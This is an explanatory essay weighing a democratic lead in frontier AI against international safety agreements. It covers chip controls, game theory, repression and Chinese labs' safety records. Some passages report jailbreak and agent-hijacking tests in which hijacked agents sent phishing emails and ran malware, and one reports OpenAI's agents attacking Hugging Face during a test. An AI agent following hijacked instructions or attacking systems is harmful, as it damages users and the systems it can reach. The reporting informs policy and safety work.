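# Should democratic leadership in frontier AI come before international agreement on safety?

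## What the two priorities are and where they conflict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and both governments expect the technology to shape military strength and economic growth. The models also pose dangers that cross borders. People may misuse them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or may lose control of them, which means no longer being able to direct, correct or shut them down. These concerns have led to two aims, that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states, especially China, and that rival states agree on safety rules that bind all of them.

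Most people who argue about this want both a democratic lead in frontier AI and international agreement on safety, but they disagree about which should take priority when the two conflict. The leadership-first view favors the lead, and the coordination-first view favors the agreement. How often the two conflict depends on what "lead", "coordination" and "priority" mean, and people on both sides use all three words loosely.

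### What counts as a lead

The simplest measure of a lead is the number of months a follower needs to match the leader's present capability. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that David Sacks, who once ran AI policy at the White House, put the American lead at six to nine months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an estimate of "at least several months" in its policy paper *2028* (2026), but warns that such figures are uncertain. It would like the lead to be 12 to 24 months.

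*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a performance gap of just 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast each side's scores are rising, so the figure does not contradict Sacks.

A country can also lead in compute, the computing power (chiefly specialised chips) that companies use to train and run models. The American advantage looks far larger here. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) puts the US share of the world's compute at 74 percent, a White House figure taken from *Fortune*. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing performance of the chips made by Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says the gap in models is much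 narrower because Chinese laboratories get around export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad) and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Kumari instead stresses that Chinese engineers have learned to get more out of each chip, and both explanations could be true.

It is less clear who is ahead on adoption. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, made up 41 percent of last year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the *Fortune* figures that Kumari reports. One measurement firm found that some of them handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the price of American models. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Washington judges progress by computing scale, market value and benchmarks,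 while Beijing looks at how deeply AI has entered public services and industry. A "democratic lead" could therefore grow on one measure while it shrinks on another.

### What coordination can mean

"Coordination on safety" is an equally broad term. In its least demanding form, it means exchanging information. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives an example from November 2026, when the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected them to share methods for testing models before release.

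More demanding agreements would restrict what states and companies do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked some of them by difficulty in September 2026, and the Associated Press summarised his ranking in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He ranked a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible. Compulsory tests before release, perhaps under a global standards body, came next, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. He ranked a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development as the hardest to achieve.

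A leader gives up more with each step along this scale. It gives up practically nothing by joining an incident hotline, and nothing it should want to keep by accepting a ban on bioweapons work. A limit on development directly affects its lead. The temptation to cheat also rises along the scale, and so does the need for verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep an agreement. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) call verification essential where trust is scarce and describe the science of it as nascent.

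Coordination does not require a treaty between two powers. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, among them the UN, the African Union and NATO, and found that the bodies had similar aims but pursued them by different means. This is good evidence that states with little in common can agree on aims. But the aims Turbov lists include accountability for algorithms, data protection and retraining workers. They do not include a limit on how fast anyone may train a stronger model, which is where the two priorities conflict.

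### Three senses of priority

An American company might be ready to train its next model when its safety staff ask for six more months to study faults in the current one. A Chinese rival would carry on in the meantime. If the rival kept its speed, the delay would shorten the American lead by six months. On Sacks's estimate, that would leave a lead of between zero and three months. With the lead that Anthropic hopes for, it would leave between six and eighteen.

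Subtracting the length of a company's pause in training from the country's lead gives only a rough estimate of the lead that remains. Other American companies may keep training, in which case the company loses ground but the country does not. A rival that depends on distillation cannot copy a model that does not exist yet, so delaying the leader may delay the follower too. The company can also use the chips freed from training to serve more customers, making up in adoption some of what it gives up in capability.

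Should it wait? The answer depends partly on which sense of "priority" one has in mind.

**Priority in time** means pursuing one goal before the other. Someone who puts the lead first in this sense would train models now and negotiate later. They could still care more about the agreement than about the lead, if they think talks will go better later. One could also pursue both at once, as the US government says it is doing.

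**Priority in conflict** is about which aim gives way, and it is the sense that defines the leadership-first and coordination-first views. The coordination-first view does not by itself tell the company to wait alone, because a delay that nobody else matches is not an agreement. The two views divide over deals with a rival that would end the lead. If both sides stop for six months, the gap between them hardly changes, and a supporter of either view could sign. If they instead agree to a fixed ceiling on capability, the follower catches up while the leader stays at the ceiling, and the lead is gone. Much the same happens if the follower demands an end to export controls in return for signing, or if it can cheat without detection. The strictest coordination-first proposals would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until it can be made safely, and their supporters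 openly say this is worth losing the American lead.

Amodei's position falls between these. According to Kumari, he argues that democracies can slow down for safety only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would move ahead if democracies slowed further. By Sacks's figure for that lead, a six-month delay would only just fit within it.

**Priority as a condition** is the claim that one aim cannot be achieved without the other. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. If that is right, even someone who cares only about the agreement should hesitate over the six-month delay, because it reduces democracies' bargaining power. The condition can also run the other way. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes,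 governance cannot be limited to a democratic coalition. A lead would then give no protection until an agreement covers the states outside the coalition.

This last sense affects how the argument can be settled. Whether a lead helps bring about an agreement is a question of fact, and history and models of bargaining offer some evidence on it. Whether to give up a lead for an agreement also depends on how bad one thinks each failure would be, even when the terms are known. Advocates often argue that a lead is useful in negotiations and then conclude that it should never be traded away in them.

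### Why rivals may fail to agree

Two ideas from game theory and one from international relations come up constantly in this debate.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two companies in this position would both start training, even though each would prefer that they both wait. Promises do little to prevent this outcome because each company gains by breaking its own, so avoiding it requires enforcement.

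In an *assurance game*, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only because it fears being left behind. Each would keep to a joint delay if it could see the other doing the same, so good verification may be enough to sustain one.

A *security dilemma* arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both may end up less secure even though neither planned to attack. For instance, American officials describe chip controls as protection, while Chinese officials see them as containment.

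Whether the training decision resembles a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what each side thinks it would gain by continuing alone. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that expects to lose control of its next model would not want to be the only one still training, so its situation is closer to an assurance game. Disagreements about how rivals behave are therefore often disagreements about how dangerous the technology is.

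### From the pause letter to autumn 2026

The proposal to stop and wait reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter did not mention China. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks they would use the pause to study.

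Amodei had by then given the leadership-first view its best-known form in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped its opponents would eventually decide they were better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that month that nobody wins such a race without knowing how to control the AI it produces.

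By autumn 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about the speed of AI development, though not about China. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, he called for pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. Leicht and Singer mention a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies ask for the tools to make pacing possible. Altman moved some way towards the coordination-first view when he wrote, as quoted in The Times of Israel, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

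Anthropic and OpenAI have money at stake. Both were preparing very large share offerings, though OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026. The policies in Anthropic's paper (tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports) would all handicap the company's Chinese competitors or open markets to its products. That is a reason to look for outside evidence when Anthropic argues for something that would raise its revenue, though the case for these policies may still be sound and a real slowdown would cost Anthropic too. Amodei conceded part of this in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he ranked AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to say.

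When the two priorities conflict, the US government puts leadership first. President Trump rejected calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, which the US government funds. His administration still makes agreements that don't threaten the American lead. In November he and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US tightened its limits on chips the same week. At home the administration relies on a voluntary accord in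 which six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government wants military and economic advantage over China, but it is divided internally. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Congress is divided as well. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, says that a moratorium would forfeit the edge over China, while Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

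The Chinese government publicly calls for coordination. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for AI that stays under human control, a larger role for the United Nations and an early consensus on global rules. In September he told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate than to compete, according to a state news agency report carried by Guangming Online, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Yet when American companies proposed to slow down, his foreign ministry rejected the proposal, using the word "fearmongering". Self-interest explains much of both responses. A country that is behind gains from rules that restrain the leader, and Xi's objection to "overstretching the national security concept" would weaken the case for American chip controls if others accepted it. China also hosts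 the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It gains much less from a slowdown proposed by the leader and combined with tighter chip controls. Leicht and Singer think that the refusal reflects current relations and may soften if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Critics object to the companies' plan for different reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver, The Times of Israel reports. As a smaller competitor, he would be among those excluded from that group. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks a coordinated slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" today, and would rather see governments hold companies liable and restrict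 their access to electricity and water. The Toda Peace Institute wants a UN process on verification and a body, not controlled by any single coalition, with the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Researchers and peace institutes have much less money at stake than the laboratories do, though an institute that works on international governance has its own reasons to favor the UN.

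## Why an authoritarian lead is thought to be worse

Supporters of the leadership-first view think that falling behind an authoritarian state would do more harm than going without an agreement. They nearly always have China in mind. Amodei and Anthropic made the fullest case for this in 2026, he in two long essays and the company in its paper *2028*. It comes down to four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give the state that leads in it decisive military and economic power.
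2. Advanced AI will let rulers repress people without relying on other people to carry out the repression.
3. Rule of that kind could become permanent.
4. The leading state will shape the rules that the rest of the world follows.

Only part of this concern depends on who is ahead. A state needs a lead in AI to dominate other countries, but it may not need one to repress its own people. This difference affects which policies the argument can justify.

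### Whether a lead brings domination

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* is about models that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Their owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he likens to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines 100 million such geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. A nation that faced them without powerful AI, or even with AI three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen fighting marines from the Second World War.

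Three years is longer than any lead now under discussion. Sacks estimates a lead of six to nine months, and Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24. The gap may be narrower still on some tasks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, that could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks autonomously. The comparison with swordsmen therefore gives little idea of what a lead of months would bring.

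Even a short lead could matter a great deal if it grows. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so whoever is ahead when this recursive self-improvement begins may widen their lead. If he is right, the size of the lead today matters less than who holds it at that point.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first to AGI (AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work) would give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for complete world domination. AI progress may be so continuous that no single step lets a state overpower a rival one level behind, though people who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine such a step. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

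The two philosophers give several reasons why a gap of fifteen levels would be hard to open:

- **Weapons production.** They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.
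- **Catching up.** Pushing the frontier forward may cost more and more for each gain, while a follower can use distillation to close part of the gap.
- **Theft.** On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies reach level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival that steals a model has caught up, provided it has the skill to run and improve it.
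- **Sabotage.** A state that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's data centers, or even to fire missiles at them.

The last of these is a reason to doubt domination, but not a reassuring one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the reply that recursive self-improvement would open the gap anyway. They answer that very fast development makes loss of control more likely, and that if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage.

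They call their own case inconclusive, and their payoff table supports this. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. The reduction is based on judgement, not measurement. Even with the new numbers, racing never does worse than holding back. The two are equal if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing gets 1 and holding back gets 0. Doubts about domination weaken the case for racing, but they don't defeat it without further arguments about risk and how rivals respond.

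Anthropic itself describes how a lead in models could fail to be decisive. It says that China has abundant, cheap energy and could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services more quickly. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, Chinese models remain slightly behind American ones, but the balance of power shifts toward China anyway. If faster adoption can do that, then industry and energy matter as well as the quality of the best model.

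Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to conquest, since a country that has them can threaten to use them against an army of drones. Amodei is not sure this threat would deter a rival with powerful AI. The AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A rival might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei concedes that these things may not be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. This is a reasonable argument for precautions, which could include a lead in AI and better protection for nuclear forces, which Amodei also recommends.

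His reply about other defenses supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. He argues that using drones to fight drones and improving cyberdefense would take AI "comparably" powerful to the attacker's. But a country can have comparable AI without being ahead. It would need to lead only if a rival might otherwise gain a runaway advantage.

There is better support for a more modest claim, that a lead of a few months is enough to give a hostile state a serious advantage, though one far short of world domination. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working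 exploits, with some runs costing less than $50. Anthropic gave selected partners early access, and says that Firefox's makers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile state could have spent the same months breaking into systems.

### Repression without enforcers

Dictators need police, soldiers and informers. Amodei argues that this need has always limited repression, because people often refuse to be as inhumane as their orders require. Powerful AI might remove that limit. He imagines armed drones that follow every citizen, and systems that read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government. AI companions could also shape a person's opinions over years, so that fewer people would want to resist.

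The main evidence comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, live. Anthropic says that security agencies there have systematically used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications on a scale that people alone could not achieve, and that China exports these technologies to other autocrats. This is strong evidence that the Chinese government will use AI for repression when it can, but weaker evidence that AI can replace enforcers. So far the technology has multiplied what each officer can do, but people still staff the agencies and make the arrests.

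Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties. But an army can use many of these models without a contract, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI as a threat to American security, at least seven Chinese developers now release the weights of highly capable models.

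China did all of this without leading in AI. It built the surveillance system in Xinjiang with tools much older than today's frontier models, and its army can use models that trail the American ones. Amodei acknowledges that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China, and that even a balance of power between states could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

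A democratic lead would then do little for people living under such a government. Keeping powerful AI from the government would do more. This is one reason Amodei wants to deny China chips, though he expects that to work for a few years at most. He also hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could limit abuses inside autocracies, partly by using intelligence services to disrupt those governments from within. A nuclear-armed state would have good reason to treat that as an attack. The evidence on repression therefore supports delaying an autocracy's access to AI more directly than it supports staying ahead of that autocracy.

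### Whether such rule would last

Dictatorships have fallen when soldiers refused to fire, when officials changed sides, when an opposition organised in secret, or when a foreign power defeated them. An automated army would not refuse to fire, and surveillance could find an opposition before it organised. A regime with the best AI would have little to fear from abroad. Amodei adds that a population without powerful AI could not defend itself against a government that had it.

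This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has observed it. Amodei presents it as a possibility, and warns early in the essay that he does not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood. There are also reasons to expect trouble within such a regime. Rulers would still age, and their deputies would still compete to succeed them, with more at stake if one person's orders controlled the whole army. However, an AI that watched everyone would watch the deputies too. The regime would also have to keep control of its AI indefinitely.

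The weak evidence matters because the argument depends so heavily on an AI-enabled dictatorship being permanent. If the dictatorship collapsed after some decades, it would still be a terrible loss, but later generations could recover. A permanent one begins to look comparable to human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's domination, though they leave this out of their payoffs. Someone who doubts that tyranny would be permanent should be more willing to give up a lead in exchange for a lower risk of extinction.

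### Who writes the rules

Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape the rules and norms for everyone else. In its first scenario for 2028, the United States and its allies have a commanding lead, which makes them more attractive partners, so more countries adopt American AI and join the coalition that sets the norms. The lead then grows.

Models can spread a government's views abroad. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also reported in its press release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent from January 2025. Yet the best American model beat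 the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark in the same evaluation. DeepSeek gained its influence while its models trailed, so a democratic lead in capability would not by itself have prevented it.

Countries with more capable AI do not consistently do more to regulate it, either. The Future of Life Institute describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation, though no European company is at the frontier. The United States has the strongest models, but its president opposes global regulation. A lead gives a country the opportunity to shape international rules, but its government must also want those rules.

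Rules can also spread without a commanding lead. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resembled those made at an international summit in Seoul. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab later published risk evaluations that followed American and British methods and even used British government software. This partly supports Anthropic's position, since China was copying practices from democracies. But the practices spread through shared expertise, and some were adopted only on paper. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers published its account in 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

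### How Chinese laboratories handle safety

If Chinese laboratories took less care than American ones, a Chinese lead would be more dangerous for everyone, whatever Beijing intended. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

Anthropic's figure counts publications, so it understates how much testing happens in China. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it has anonymised most of the results. Outsiders cannot use anonymous results to judge a particular model.

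The most cited comparison is the September 2025 evaluation in which CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tried to hijack agents built on the models. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

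CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The method may also have made the gap look larger than it is for some users. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the companies' own services. This can only be true of models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, and not of GPT-5 or Opus 4. Local copies lack any filters that a company adds to its own service, but people who download DeepSeek's models also use them without those filters.

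Testers outside the US government found similar weaknesses. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on the original R1, which blocked none. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation with no obvious reason to favour American companies, tested leading models against 31 jailbreak methods, giving higher scores for stronger safeguards. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. But just 40 percent of all models scored above 80, so strong resistance to jailbreaks was uncommon overall.

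A newer and broader comparison supports the same conclusion. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. The American xAI, the Chinese DeepSeek and the French Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. No company scored above a D+ on planning for existential risks. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI and may grade harshly, but that would not explain the differences between companies.

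The best American laboratories are clearly ahead on safety, but it is less clear that democracy is the reason, because xAI and Mistral come from democracies and scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Resources may explain some of the gap. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, several people said that American limits on chips leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. People in China have an obvious interest in making that argument, but it is not absurd, since a company short of chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

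China's political system shapes what its laboratories worry about. According to the Asia Society account, they generally treat safety as compliance, and officials focus more on politically sensitive content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. This has started to change. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that an influential Chinese standards body had added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its framework, while keeping its emphasis on content. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, which also reported a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and a new safety department at ByteDance. In May Concordia AI had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. If a Chinese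 laboratory took the lead soon, it would probably have weaker safeguards than Anthropic or OpenAI, but the evidence does not show that this would still be true in five years.

### The same power at home

Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party. As with China, he fears that a government could turn AI on its own citizens. Laws that stop a democratic government from using its army or intelligence services this way work partly because those services employ many people, some of whom would refuse. But a handful of people could operate a drone army alone. He adds that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

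Voters in a democracy can remove their leaders, and courts can overrule them, protections that China lacks. These protections are slow, however, and an election two years away would not stop the quick or secret seizure of power that Amodei worries about. Courts also have to apply the law as it stands, and he identifies gaps in American law, such as the government's ability to buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. In his earlier essay, he writes that recording all public conversations would probably be constitutional, and that AI could now transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

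In one recent case the restraint came from a company. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, but a government can often find another supplier. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were already seeking defense work.

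A company may not even know whether a government has respected its limits. Reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's AI, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Requiring a human to decide does not specify how carefully that person must check what the AI recommends.

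Amodei's safeguards address many of these weaknesses. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate, and supports new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes more specific measures:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight.
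- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, including in law enforcement.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying data for bulk surveillance.
- Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.
- AI companies should divide power internally more than ordinary companies do. He gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example.

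The ban on domestic use is the easiest to defend, because it gives up no advantage in a contest with China. The off switch is harder, because it protects citizens only if the executive cannot disable it, and developers cannot yet train a weapon to recognise legitimate authority reliably enough. Most of the list also requires the government to pass new laws limiting its own power. Promises by companies are a poor substitute for such laws. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own when their models neared dangerous thresholds.

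Democracies might gain a lead within months, while a constitutional amendment could take years. If the lead comes first, a few officials or executives will for a time hold the power that Amodei fears without the new safeguards to limit them.

### A lead for democracies or for the United States

Anthropic uses "democracies", "the US and its allies" and "America" interchangeably. It writes in its summary that democracies must lead, but in its first scenario every frontier laboratory is in the United States. These goals differ because, if advanced AI gives decisive power over other countries, an American lead would give Washington that power over France and Japan as well as China.

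The premises about repression and permanence concern the kind of government that holds the technology, so they would support a lead by any stable democracy. Supporting an American lead specifically also requires assuming that only the United States can realistically stay ahead of China and that it will remain a democracy under the rule of law. Anthropic has a good case for the first assumption because the leading laboratories are American, although their chips also depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The second is a prediction about American politics, and Amodei's own worries about abuse at home are reasons to be less sure of it.

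Allies would also depend on decisions made in Washington. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under an export-control directive. Amodei would give allies more of a stake through a coalition whose members share chips, intelligence and defenses and must reject AI-powered repression. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the United States would still decide what its laboratories build and who may use it. An ally worried about domination would want some say in those decisions.

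## How a lead would be kept and whether it buys time for safety

Supporters of putting democratic leadership first mostly rely on chips to keep democracies ahead. China has skilled engineers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but it cannot make enough advanced chips, and the companies that can are in the United States and allied countries. If those countries limit what China can buy, they may gain time, and they could spend some of it on safety without Beijing's consent. The plan therefore depends on whether the limits hold and whether anyone uses the extra time for safety.

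### From chip controls to a wider gap

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips, the most important of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) dates American cooperation with the Netherlands on EUV machines to 2019. Feith is a former National Security Council official who favors tighter controls.

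American rules also stop Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei has to rely on Chinese factories, whose best process is the one Nvidia last used for the A100. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's when he wrote and, under those plans, would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. One research firm estimated that Huawei could make the processors for up to 1.5 million chips in 2025, but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 of them.

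With fewer chips, a laboratory trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments. Anthropic argues that running fewer experiments matters most over time, because researchers find better training methods by experimenting. Some critics expect scarcity to make Chinese laboratories more inventive. Anthropic replies that better methods get more out of each chip but don't replace chips, so the laboratory with more chips gains more from every discovery. Recursive self-improvement would increase this advantage, since that laboratory could also run more AI systems that do research.

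Executives at Chinese laboratories name compute as their main constraint, which supports the first part of this argument. However, a shortage of chips need not produce an equally large gap between the best models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or serve a large market. A Chinese laboratory can likewise put most of its chips into one flagship model. Controls should therefore hold back China's AI industry as a whole more than its best model, which is what most estimates of the lead measure.

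### How chips and abilities leak out

Smuggling gets a large amount of computing power past export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred, undetected smuggling. According to Feith, American prosecutors allege that one $2.5 billion scheme aimed to move servers to China through Malaysia.

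Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips they could not legally import. Export law covered chip sales but not remote access. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could raise China's AI compute by more than 60 percent.

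New technical evidence suggests that restricted chips have helped produce some of China's best models. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers, and the pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132, while its Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China, have 148 or 152. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports traces of these patterns in published weights. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell.

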